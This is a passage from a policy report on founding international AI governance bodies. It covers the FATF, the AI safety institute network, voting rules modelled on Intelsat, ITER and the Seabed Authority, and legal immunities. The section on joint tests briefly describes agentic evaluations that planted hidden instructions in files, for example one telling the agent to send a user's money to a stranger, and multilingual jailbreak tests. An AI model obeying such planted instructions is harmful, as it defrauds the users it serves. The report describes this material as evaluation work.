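Critics of clubs object that a few governments make rules for everyone else. The FATF is the clearest case. U4, a research center on corruption, points out that the FATF's admission test favors countries with large populations, economies or banking sectors. The FATF also publishes a grey list and a blacklist of countries with weak controls. Banks tend to treat customers from those countries as riskier, which can make trade and borrowing more expensive.

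Between 2010 and 2020 the FATF listed 65 jurisdictions. None was in the G7, and only Argentina and Turkey were in the G20. More than a third of the UN's least developed countries have been on the grey list at some point, according to IFC Review's *A united front*. These figures don't prove bias, since poor countries may well have weaker controls. But a government that must spend scarce money on bank supervision has reason to resent rules it had no vote on. The FATF partly conceded the point in June 2024, when it changed its criteria to focus on higher-income countries.

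Supporters can point out that the rules have spread well beyond the members. Regulation Asia's *FATF* (2019) reported that the FATF had 36 member countries and two member organizations by 2019, while 205 jurisdictions had committed to its standards and agreed to be evaluated. Few treaties attract so many governments. Nine regional bodies carry out much of the evaluation work and take part in the plenary as associate members, which gives outsiders a voice but not a vote of their own. The FSB similarly reaches about 70 additional jurisdictions through six regional groups.

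But FATF members have not always followed through on their commitments. In 1992, all but two of its member governments had signed the UN's drug trafficking convention, but only ten had ratified it. The FATF has been much better at getting governments to adopt rules than at making the rules work. In 2019, thirty years after its founding, its ministers wrote that few countries had fully shown that their authorities could find out who really owns a company.

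An AI club would also have less leverage than the FATF. Nearly all countries need access to international banking, so a warning from the FATF would harm almost any of them. An AI club's nearest equivalent would be control over exports of advanced chips and models, which would put little pressure on a country that makes its own.

The legitimacy problem is more serious for some AI tasks than for others. A group of ten governments can compare methods for testing models without anyone else's permission, and others can ignore the results. If the same group decided which countries may buy advanced chips, the excluded countries would have a strong claim to a vote, or at least a hearing. Founders can reduce resentment by examining their own members first, as the FATF did, and by publishing the criteria before they judge anyone else.

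## Networks of national AI institutes

Founding a network of national institutes takes even less legal work than founding a club. Existing public bodies agree to cooperate, and each keeps its own staff, budget and legal powers. The main example in AI is the network of AI safety institutes, which ten members launched in 2024.

### How governments found a network

Governments usually begin a network with a joint statement that names its subject and participants. They can add terms of reference, which set out who may join, how often members meet and who speaks for them. One member acts as coordinator, arranging meetings and circulating drafts. Pairs of institutes can also sign memoranda of understanding, usually non-binding, on matters such as joint tests and staff exchanges.

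Bilateral agreements can come before a network's joint statement. The American and British institutes signed a memorandum in April 2024, the month before the network issued its statement. Also in April, the EU and the United States announced that the EU's AI Office would develop evaluation tools with the American institute, according to the Atlantic Council, a US think tank.

None of these documents creates a legal person, so when members test a model together, one of them has to run the test in its own name and pay for it. Each institute's legal status in its own country therefore matters to its partners. Britain's AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of a government department, so a minister can redirect its work.

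Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to create an institute and might choose a different form. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) make a case for a GmbH, a German limited company, partly because of pay and flexibility. Wählisch (2026) noted in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that by September the government had still not settled what should happen when the institute's researchers find a serious risk. Partners will want to know this before they send the institute sensitive findings.

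### From the Seoul statement to a new name

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the EU announced a "shared ambition" to develop a network. The announcement, published by the UK government as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), lists steps that governments "may" take, including sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, but imposes no duties.

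Six months later, on 21 November, the institutes launched the network in San Francisco. The members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which became the first chair, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but were not members. Kenya had not signed, but US officials announced in September that it would be the final member for the time being, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted that China, which had attended the first AI summit in 2023, was also absent.

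The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) describes the network as a forum with four priorities: research, testing, shared guidance and the inclusion of other countries. Members would act in line with their own mandates and share results "as appropriate". The statement contains no budget, voting rule or admission test. At the launch, funders promised more than $11 million for research into AI-generated content (Jackson, *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, 2024), but the members continued to pay for their own work.

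The two largest institutes then changed direction. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In June the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose tasks include guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

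The network dropped "safety" from its name too. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The narrower focus probably made it easier for the United States to stay. NIST has since published the network's agreed practices in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

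The same ten members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first best-practice document, on automated evaluation of language models. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance is for outside evaluators. It covers choosing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping proper logs. The members plan to address AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) next.

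### What the joint tests found

The institutes have published three joint testing exercises. For the first, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on public benchmarks. Their experts met weekly, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the scores:

| Institute | School mathematics, % correct | Reading comprehension, F1 score |
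|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On the mathematics test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore's first score was still more than six points below the American one. When the teams shared their code and logs, they found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. If a law had required a score of 90 percent, the same model would have failed in Singapore and passed in the other two countries because of these software settings.

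The reading comprehension test used the F1 score, which combines how much of the right answer a model gives with how little it adds that is wrong. The gap in these scores arose instead because the American team wrote more detailed instructions and asked the model to reason first, while the others gave it basic instructions. None of these scores is wrong, but a regulator would need to know whether a test measures what a model does with little help or the best it can do.

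In the second exercise, published in February 2025, Singapore's institute tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models with public weights, in ten languages. Members helped translate more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Another model judged the answers, and people who knew the languages checked its judgments. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human reviewers accepted an average of 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaking, but on privacy the English answers did worse than those in some other languages.

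The automated judge disagreed with the reviewers on 18.9 percent of Japanese answers and 15 percent of Telugu ones. Most often, the judge had accepted an answer because it included a warning, even though the model then gave the harmful information. The Canadian reviewers found that some prompts didn't work under Canadian law. One copyright prompt, for example, concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. An international test of lawful behavior therefore has to specify which country's law applies.

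The second exercise also had a cybersecurity part, for which Britain ran 40 agentic tasks and more than 130,000 prompts. The institutes agreed on a common set-up before they began, which saved time compared with the first exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

In July 2025 the institutes moved on to testing agents. Singapore led tests of whether two models would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, using simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an average pass rate of about 46 percent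 for the larger model and 23 percent for the smaller one.

These rates are alarming, but the larger model's 54 percent failure rate includes more than harmful actions, since an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent task or being unable to use its tools. In English, about 30 percent of innocent tasks failed in execution. The samples were also small. With 156 tasks and one run, a pass rate of 46 percent has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so many differences between languages could be due to chance. The two automated judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the judge and the language.

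In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open models hacking puzzles and varied one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected success far more than the wording of the prompt or the removal of a tool. One model reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) in about 81 percent of its failures on the harder benchmark. Doubling the limit hardly helped, so the model had been using tokens without making progress. Tests like these can keep a small institute from paying for computing power that wouldn't change its results.

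The exercises are good evidence that institutes can find and fix one another's mistakes, but weaker evidence that a network can test the newest models, since the named models were all already public. The American and British institutes did test OpenAI's o1 before its release, but as a pair rather than through the network (NIST, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*).

The members also did not take part equally. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded each institute's role in the three exercises and found that the leaders always ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. There is no documented case of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise, and the records can't show whether either wanted to. But a member that only translates and annotates learns less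 about how to test a model independently. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

The United States did not take part in the third exercise, although the cybersecurity teams used software its institute had written. By November 2026, no fourth exercise had appeared.

### An international report with a national secretariat

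The International AI Safety Report relies more directly on one national institute, the AI Security Institute, which still hosted its secretariat as of the 2026 edition. British civil servants organize the work, while Bengio and a team of independent experts decide the report's content. An advisory panel comments on drafts. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated the panel's members for the first full edition, in January 2025.

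This arrangement needed no legal personality, scale of contributions or host country agreement. It also included countries outside the institutes' network, because a government needed only to nominate an expert. China and India both did so.

A future British government could end the secretariat by cutting its budget, and the other countries would have no vote on the decision. A founder who copies this model should ask the host government to commit money for several editions and should find a second government ready to take over. Written rules on who controls the text would also help, since the host pays the staff who handle it.

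### How securities regulators exchange confidential information

A network can share confidential information without a treaty, as securities regulators have shown. In 2002 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which has a permanent secretariat in Madrid, adopted a multilateral memorandum on exchanging information for investigations. About 130 regulators have signed it.

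Suppose the French regulator suspects that someone used inside information to trade through a broker in Singapore. It writes to the Singaporean regulator, describing the suspected conduct and the records it needs. The Singaporean regulator uses its own legal powers to get the records from the broker and sends them to the French regulator, which must keep them confidential. The French regulator may use them to enforce securities law, but it needs permission for purposes that the request and the memorandum do not cover.

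The memorandum isn't legally binding and doesn't override national law. A regulator can refuse a request that conflicts with its country's law or essential interests, but not merely because the suspected conduct would be legal there.

Such a loose agreement works because of the admission test. An applicant answers a detailed questionnaire and supplies the laws that support its answers. It must show that it can:

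- obtain bank and brokerage records;
- find out who really owns or controls an account;
- take statements from people involved;
- pass all of this to a foreign regulator;
- keep secret what it receives in return.

Experts from other regulators check an applicant's answers, and a committee of regulators decides whether it can sign. An applicant whose powers fall short has to seek changes in the law first, and several countries loosened their bank secrecy rules for this reason. Members therefore know before they send information that the recipient can protect it and provide similar help in return. Requests under the memorandum rose from 56 in 2003 to more than 3,000 a year by the mid-2010s.

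A single memorandum also saves a lot of negotiation. If every pair of *n* bodies signed a separate agreement, they would need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 of them, which is 45 for the ten members of the AI network and 8,385 for 130 regulators.

An AI version of the admission test could check whether an institute can legally keep model information from competitors, other ministries and freedom-of-information requesters, and whether it can pass that information on. Most securities regulators can compel a broker to hand over records, but the British AI institute depends on developers' goodwill, and a developer may not agree to let it share what it receives. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible but withhold dangerous material, such as test questions on biological weapons and effective jailbreaks. Institutes that passed the test could start by exchanging their own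 material of this kind, which they could do without asking any developer.

### Dependence on national governments

Speed is the network's clearest advantage. The institutes finished their first joint test within six months of the Seoul statement, before they formally launched the network. They also employ people who build and run tests, which a new treaty organization would have to recruit. Their influence spreads partly through software. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, the British institute's free testing tool. Institutes can adopt it without a parliament's approval, and those that use the same tool can compare results more easily.

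But one government can quickly disrupt this cooperation. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies finished their own reviews. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The institute regained access after 17 days, Cavanaugh and Camilleri report. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) called the reversal a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work.

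Britain coordinated the network at the time, and the United States was a member. Neither founding text gave Britain a right to the models or a procedure for settling the dispute. A treaty could have given it both, but the White House would probably not have accepted one that let foreign testers see new American models before its own agencies had finished. Founders can reduce the risk by spreading the work among several institutes and continuing to test public models when access to others stops.

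States without an institute have no obvious body to send to a network. The third exercise included Hindi and Telugu without an Indian member, and the automated judges did worst on those two languages and Kiswahili. India could have helped find the errors earlier. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, proposed adding associate members and observers, which would let such states take part before they can run tests themselves.

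China's absence doesn't stop other countries' institutes from testing Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The British institute has evaluated two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but it can't evaluate Chinese models that haven't been released. Chinese officials also have little reason to trust tests they had no part in designing.

*Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends a central secretariat, possibly rotating among members, to manage admissions, draft terms of reference and raise money. This would make the network less dependent on whichever government is coordinating it, but would not give the network the power to make a developer delay a model or to settle a disagreement between two institutes about whether the model is safe. In the first exercise, the teams could settle their disagreement over mathematics scores by finding an error in the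 code. That would not help if they agreed on the results but one government considered the risk acceptable and another did not.

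## Deciding who may join and how votes are counted

When two governments disagree about whether a model is safe, an international body can settle the matter only if its members have agreed how to vote. Founders usually negotiate membership and voting together, because a state that expects to lose every important vote has little reason to join.

Some legal forms largely determine who may join and how votes are counted. Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, and the Assembly decides who sits on any subsidiary organ it creates. Specialized agencies write their own rules, but most have open membership and equal votes. The World Health Organization, for instance, must admit any UN member that accepts its constitution. A treaty organization outside the UN, a club or a private association can set its own membership and voting rules.

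### Founding members and later members

Founders can invite every state or start with a few. The United States preferred a small group for Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States wanted to move fast and expected developing countries to accept its terms later. The treaty listed nineteen prospective members when it opened for signature in August 1964 (UK Treaty Series, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966).

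The founders must also decide whose consent a later applicant needs. Intersputnik, the Soviet-led rival to Intelsat, required almost no consent. A state only had to declare that it shared the organization's goals and accepted its obligations, according to the treaty text in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972). Any member of the International Telecommunication Union could join Intelsat, but the governing committee set the financial terms. WAICO's Council must approve each applicant.

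ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, has the strictest admission rule of the three cases in this section. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) requires a unanimous decision to admit a new member. ITER still has its original seven members. A unanimity rule would let the United States or China keep the other out of an AI body indefinitely.

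An AI body would also have to decide how to treat Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Taiwan's government ratified Intelsat's permanent treaty in 1972 but withdrew in December 1976, and the People's Republic of China joined eight months later. The World Trade Organization includes both, having admitted Taiwan as a "separate customs territory". An AI treaty could use that wording, although Beijing might not accept it again.

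### Companies, regional organizations and observers

Intelsat let companies vote. Each government signed the main treaty and either signed a second, commercial agreement itself or named a public or private telecommunications body to sign it. The United States named Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, and Comsat cast the American votes. This arrangement would be harder to copy for AI, because the United States has several competing developers and could hardly let one of them vote for the rest.

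Companies can also have seats, as vaccine manufacturers do on the board of Gavi, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). A body that tests models has more reason to be careful about this, since a developer with a vote could help decide whether its own product passes. Observer status is safer, as developers could attend and speak but not vote. They would leave the room when members discussed their own or a competitor's model.

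Regional organizations can be full members. Euratom, the EU's nuclear energy community, is a member of ITER, but France is not. The network of AI institutes includes both the EU and France, which causes no problem as long as members don't vote. A body with formal votes would need a clause to stop the EU and its member states from both voting on the same question.

### Leaving and suspension

Intelsat members could leave on three months' notice and lost their votes as soon as they gave it. ITER's members had to stay for at least ten years, and Euratom, as the host party, can't leave at all. A member that leaves ITER still owes its share of the construction costs. ITER needs these terms because each member manufactures parts of the reactor. A shared AI computing center would need similar terms, but a body that publishes standards could let members leave easily.

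Being able to leave easily can also make members more willing to accept a voting rule. Western powers accepted equal votes in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade partly because they could easily withdraw, according to Forethought's overview.

Founders should write a suspension procedure before they need one. Under Intelsat's permanent treaty, a participant that fell three months behind on its capital payments lost its rights automatically, and the member states could expel a government that broke its obligations. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended some of Syria's rights after Syria used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections, as Wasil and colleagues recount. ITER's treaty has no such procedure, and Russia kept its seat after invading Ukraine in 2022.

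### Ways of counting votes

A unanimity rule requires every member to agree. Consensus is slightly looser and requires only that no member formally objects. Both rules protect members from being outvoted, but they also let a single state block a decision. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and sensitive technology, works by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates to its control lists. An AI body with the same rule might have to test new models against outdated standards because one member had blocked an update.

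With equal voting, each state has one vote, and a majority or two thirds can decide. With weighted voting, some states have more votes, usually because they pay more or use a service more. A double majority requires a proposal to pass two counts. In the Council of the EU, for example, most decisions need the support of 55 percent of the member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population.

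Forethought's overview, an informal literature review, reports that about 45 percent of international organizations in the decades after the Second World War used majority voting, 35 percent unanimity and 20 percent weighted votes. It also cites a survey in which about a thousand delegates to some fifty organizations rated those with consensus rules as worse at solving problems. These ratings are only the delegates' opinions, and organizations may choose consensus because their problems are harder.

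**Intelsat** gave the United States the most votes but required it to win other members' support for important decisions. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. They included long-distance domestic calls, which raised the American share. Forethought puts that share at 60.1 percent, but the treaty's annex lists 61.0. Britain had 8.4 percent, France and West Germany had 6.1 percent each, and the other fifteen members had 18.4 percent combined.

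The United States could therefore pass ordinary decisions alone. But fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and launches, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. The United States had 61 votes, so these decisions needed 73.5. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so the United States also needed some European votes. If a decision on satellites, budgets, contracts or launches needed for the first global system was stuck for sixty days, the margin fell to 8.5. Those three allies were then enough, so the Europeans could delay the system but not stop it. Newcomers could never hold more than 17 percent of the votes, so the American share could not fall below 61 × 0.83, or about 50.6 percent, which preserved the American veto.

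European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but lacked the technology. They accepted these terms partly because the treaty was temporary and required a report on permanent arrangements by 1969. The permanent treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), took effect in 1973. It created an assembly with one vote per state for general policy and a board with weighted votes to run the system. No board member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes. A decision needed either two thirds of the weighted votes, from at least four members, or the support of all but three members, whatever their share of the votes. Even with 40 percent, the United States now needed three allies to block a decision.

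**ITER**'s draft voting rules gave its largest contributor, Euratom, a smaller share of the votes than of the costs. Euratom agreed to pay 5/11 of the initial construction costs, or about 45 percent, and the other six members 1/11 each. The draft rules in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) gave Euratom three votes during construction and the others one each, with six of the nine needed to decide. Euratom and any one ally could block a decision, but the other six could outvote Euratom if they all agreed. Choosing a director-general, setting the total budget and admitting members require unanimity, regardless of voting weights. Forethought's overview differs from the draft rules in treating the cost shares as voting weights.

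The parties to the ITER fusion project found it harder to agree on a site than on votes. Europe and Japan both wanted to host the reactor, and the talks were deadlocked by December 2003. Japan gave way in June 2005. In return, Euratom promised to support a Japanese director-general, to pass Japanese suppliers work worth about 10 percent of the construction costs, and to spend €339 million on joint research in Japan. Founders of an AI body could similarly trade the headquarters, the top job and contracts for agreement on votes.

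**The International Seabed Authority**, which regulates deep-sea mining outside national waters, groups states by their interests. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea provided for the Authority, but industrialized countries rejected the convention's mining rules. By July 1994, 61 states had ratified the convention, nearly all developing countries, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994). By then, the UN Secretary-General had held four years of informal talks to win over the others. The International Seabed Authority (2022) has collected the drafts from those talks.

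The agreement that the UN General Assembly adopted that July changed the voting rules. The Authority's Council has 36 members and four voting chambers: four large consumers of the minerals, four large investors in seabed mining, four exporters, and the developing countries among the other 24. Important decisions normally need two thirds of the members voting. They fail if a majority in any chamber opposes them, so three investor states can block a decision that the other 33 members support.

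The United States' wish for weighted votes can't be the only reason it is absent from the Authority, although Forethought's overview gives that explanation. The United States signed the revised agreement in 1994, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate, which has never approved it. Founders can therefore satisfy a government's negotiators and still fail to get its legislature's approval.

Under the agreement, when the Authority's expert commission recommends approving a mining plan, the plan goes ahead unless two thirds of the Council, including a majority in each chamber, reject it. An AI testing body could publish its testers' findings under a similar rule, so that a government would need broad support to suppress a finding about a company based in its country.

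### A worked example with thirty members

Suppose an AI body has thirty members. Two of them, A and B, host most of the world's frontier computing capacity. Each pays 25 percent of the budget, and the other 28 split the remaining half equally, paying about 1.79 percent each. Every member attends and votes. The table compares equal votes, votes weighted by contribution, and a double majority, which requires a majority under both systems.

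| | Equal votes, two thirds | Weighted votes, two thirds | Double majority, two thirds of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest group that can pass a decision | Any 20 members | A, B and 10 others | A, B and 18 others |
| Can the other 28 pass a decision without A and B? | Yes | No, they have only 50 percent | No |
| Can A and B block together? | No, they need 9 allies | Yes | Yes |
| Allies that A needs to block without B | 10 | 5 | 5 |
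| Smaller members needed to block A and B | 11 | 19 | 11 |

Under equal voting, twenty members without computing centers could impose rules on those that have them, so A and B would probably refuse to join. Weighted voting protects A and B but lets them decide almost anything with ten allies, which they could attract with money or chips. The double majority protects both sides but makes decisions hard to pass.

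Lower thresholds would help. If a decision needed the support of more than half of the members, and those members had to provide more than half of the contributions, any sixteen members that included A or B could pass it. A and B could still block a decision together, but A would need fourteen allies to block one without B. This seems a reasonable rule for a testing body's routine decisions, with changes to its powers requiring two thirds of both members and contributions.

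A might object that B and fifteen smaller members could outvote it. Under weighted voting with a two-thirds rule, A can block a decision alone only if it holds more than a third of the votes. If B insisted on the same protection, the two would together hold more than two thirds and could pass anything without the other 28 members. Also requiring the support of two thirds of the members solves this, because A and B would still need eighteen others.

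The results of weighted voting depend on how founders measure the weights. Contributions are easy to verify, but using them lets members buy votes. Computing capacity is closer to what the body governs, but states would have to disclose it. A government could also gain votes by building more data centers.

### Whether the United States and China must both belong

Many people argue that no body can govern frontier AI without both the United States and China, and this is convincing for limits on developing dangerous models. If either country stays out, its developers can continue, and members will suspect they are falling behind for nothing. The Seabed Authority has a similar weakness because the United States is not a member. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits under American law, including for international waters.

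The argument is weaker for other tasks. States that host no leading developer can still set conditions for selling models in their markets, as the EU does with its AI Act. Some also control parts of the chip supply chain. Belfield points out that many steps in that chain have only one to three companies, and several of these companies are in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Their governments could block supplies to developers that avoid testing, if they would risk a dispute with Washington or Beijing. Both methods are hard to apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

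Even with both countries as members, the body may be unable to act. If each country insists on a veto, the body may be unable to publish an unwelcome finding about either one. Founders who want both countries to join should first decide which powers the body can exercise when one country objects.

### Whether a small group can set terms for others

Intelsat is good evidence that a small group can grow. More than sixty states had accepted its permanent treaty by the time the treaty took effect in 1973, and China joined in 1977. Intersputnik was easier to join but remained small, so open admission did not make up for a weaker service.

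But later members contested the founders' terms. The permanent treaty reduced American control and gave every state an equal vote in the assembly. The founders' early advantage let them build the system their way and start from a strong position, but later members could still change the rules.

The Seabed Authority shows the limits of the strategy. Most of the countries that first accepted its rules lacked the money and technology to mine the seabed, and they had to reopen the rules to attract those that had both. A group can set terms for outsiders when it controls something they need. An AI club that included the United States could set terms for most countries, but not for China, which also has WAICO as an alternative forum.

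Belfield's proposal for a joint project by the United States and its allies leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* also builds on Intelsat. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. In Forethought's proposal, most of the expected gains come from a monopoly on developing AGI and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. Voting rules could help guard against dictatorship if the leading country can't build AGI outside the project. An allied project would not have a monopoly if China kept developing its own models, so a small group of countries could start the work but would need China's agreement to finish it.

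### What states without frontier developers can gain

Most states have no frontier developer, but cyberattacks and faulty models can harm them too. They also risk spending scarce staff time on a body that regulates other countries' companies, so they will want a say in its decisions and something useful in return.

Intelsat charged every user the same rate for the same type of service, let members own their ground stations, and gave them free use of inventions from work they had jointly financed. Any five small members from one region could also claim a seat on the permanent board, whatever they had invested, up to two such seats per region. ITER's members likewise get royalty-free use of one another's project inventions for public fusion research, even though most each pay only a tenth of the cost.

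An AI body could offer computing time, tests of models in local languages, training for national evaluators and early warnings about dangerous flaws. For many governments, a warning that a model used in their hospitals gives unsafe advice in Swahili would be more useful than a vote on training limits. Poorer members could share a board seat and one technical adviser.

These benefits last only as long as the richer members want to provide them. From the 1970s, growing competition with Intelsat pushed down prices in rich countries. Because Intelsat charged everyone the same rates, prices also fell in poor countries, where they would otherwise have been much higher. But developed countries gradually lost interest in the organization, which became a private company in 2001. States that join an AI body to get computing time should therefore ask for a fixed minimum in the founding treaty and a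 vote on any plan to reduce it.

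## Securing immunities and a headquarters agreement

An international AI body needs privileges and immunities to prevent courts, tax offices and police from interfering with its work. Some legal forms come with these protections. With others, the founders must negotiate them with one government at a time.

### What each protection does

The draft Statute of the Advisory Centre, which will help poorer countries in disputes with foreign investors, contains a typical set of privileges and immunities. Under the text that UNCITRAL approved in principle in 2024, the center and its property have at least the immunity from lawsuits that its functions require. Its archives are inviolable wherever they are, so no official may search or seize them. The center pays no direct taxes or customs duties. Its staff pay no tax on their salaries and have immunity from legal process for their official acts. UN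 bodies also have inviolable premises, which the police can't enter without permission.

Suppose an AI body tests a company's model, finds that it gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent, and publishes the result. Customers cancel their contracts. The company believes the testers made a mistake and sues in the country where the body has its seat, seeking damages, withdrawal of the report and copies of the test logs. It also sues the engineer who ran the test.

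If the body has full immunity, the court has to dismiss the claim without deciding whether the test was sound. The body's next report doesn't depend on whether it can afford another lawsuit. Because its archives are inviolable, the company can't obtain the logs, which also reassures other developers whose information may be in the same files. Even if a prosecutor took the company's side, the police couldn't enter the office and seize the servers. The engineer is also immune, even after she leaves the job, because she ran the test as part of her official work. Her immunity wouldn't cover injuring someone while driving to a friend's house.

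Tax exemption wouldn't affect the lawsuit. It mainly keeps the host state from taxing other members' contributions, though it also prevents an annoyed government from sending a punitive tax bill. Visa promises let the body bring in staff and delegates whom the host might prefer to keep out.

Immunities can fail to cover people who aren't employees. UNCITRAL records that when delegates discussed the Advisory Centre in Paris in December 2025, some doubted that outsiders who took part in its work would count as "experts on mission", the UN's category for non-staff who work on its behalf. AI testing bodies often borrow people from universities and national institutes, so their founders should name contractors and seconded testers in the immunities clause.

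### Where the protections come from

A founding treaty can require every member to grant immunities. In some countries judges can apply the treaty directly, but in others they can apply it only once a national statute or order gives it effect. The treaty places no obligations on non-members.

The UN's 1946 convention on immunities, which some 160 states have joined, covers its subsidiary organs from the day the General Assembly creates them. A separate 1947 convention covers the specialized agencies, but each state chooses which agencies to apply it to, so a new agency would have to wait for states to give notice that they will apply it. Of the two, the United States has joined only the 1946 convention.

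A national statute can let a government grant immunities without a treaty. The American statute, passed in 1945, covers organizations that the United States takes part in and the president designates. Swiss law allows immunities even for some bodies that are not treaty organizations.

The host country agreement then sets out the details for the country where most of the staff work. In Paris, delegates wanted the Advisory Centre's agreement to settle how the host would tax staff who are its own nationals and how visiting experts and lawyers would enter the country. They also recommended that the interim secretariat negotiate the agreement before the Centre exists, subject to later approval by the Centre's governing committee.

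| Legal form | Where protection is automatic | What founders still have to negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| UN subsidiary organ | In all parties to the 1946 convention | Premises and visas with the host |
| Specialized agency | In its members, as far as its treaty provides | Notifications under the 1947 convention and a host country agreement |
| Other treaty organization | In its members, as far as its treaty provides | A host country agreement and any protection in non-members |
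| Hosted club | Wherever its host has protection, for staff and files that legally belong to the host | Everything, if it leaves the host |
| Private-law foundation | Nowhere | An agreement or national measure in each country |
| Network of national institutes | Nowhere as a network | Protection for joint work |

A government institute has some protection abroad, because courts generally give foreign states immunity for official acts. Britain's AI Security Institute could rely on this immunity if a developer sued it in California, but not in London.

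A body can't obtain legal status just by claiming it. In *The Charter of the Board of Peace*, Moitra examines the organization that President Trump set up in January 2026, whose charter declares that it has international legal personality. Moitra argues that an international organization also needs a will distinct from that of its members. He doubts that the Board has one, since its chairman must approve every decision and can remove any member, though he concedes that a veto alone would not disqualify it. If one government dominates an AI body, some courts are still likely to ask whether the body makes its own decisions.

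### *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*

American courts matter to any body that tests frontier models, because many of the developers are American. A 1945 US statute gives designated international organizations the "same immunity from suit" as foreign governments, which was virtually absolute at the time. Since 1976, another statute has let people sue foreign governments over some matters, chiefly their commercial activities. For decades, leading court decisions still gave international organizations the broader immunity of 1945.

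That changed with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jam et al. v. International Finance Corp* (2019). Farmers, fishermen and villagers in Gujarat, India, sued the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's lender to private business, over a nearby power plant it had financed. They said the plant had polluted the surrounding air, land and water, according to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Limits the Immunity of International Organizations* (2019). The corporation claimed complete immunity, and the lower courts agreed.

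The Supreme Court reversed them by seven votes to one. Chief Justice Roberts read "same" as a continuing link, so an organization's immunity changes whenever governments' immunity does. Perkins and Pei (2019) observed in *Jam v. International Finance Corp*, a note for the American Society of International Law, that the ruling overturned decades of precedent. Justice Breyer, dissenting, argued that the Court should consider the statute's purpose, history and consequences as well as its wording (The ALI Adviser, *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Foreign Relations 3d*). He was concerned that many organizations do their public work through contracts and loans, which a court might call commercial.

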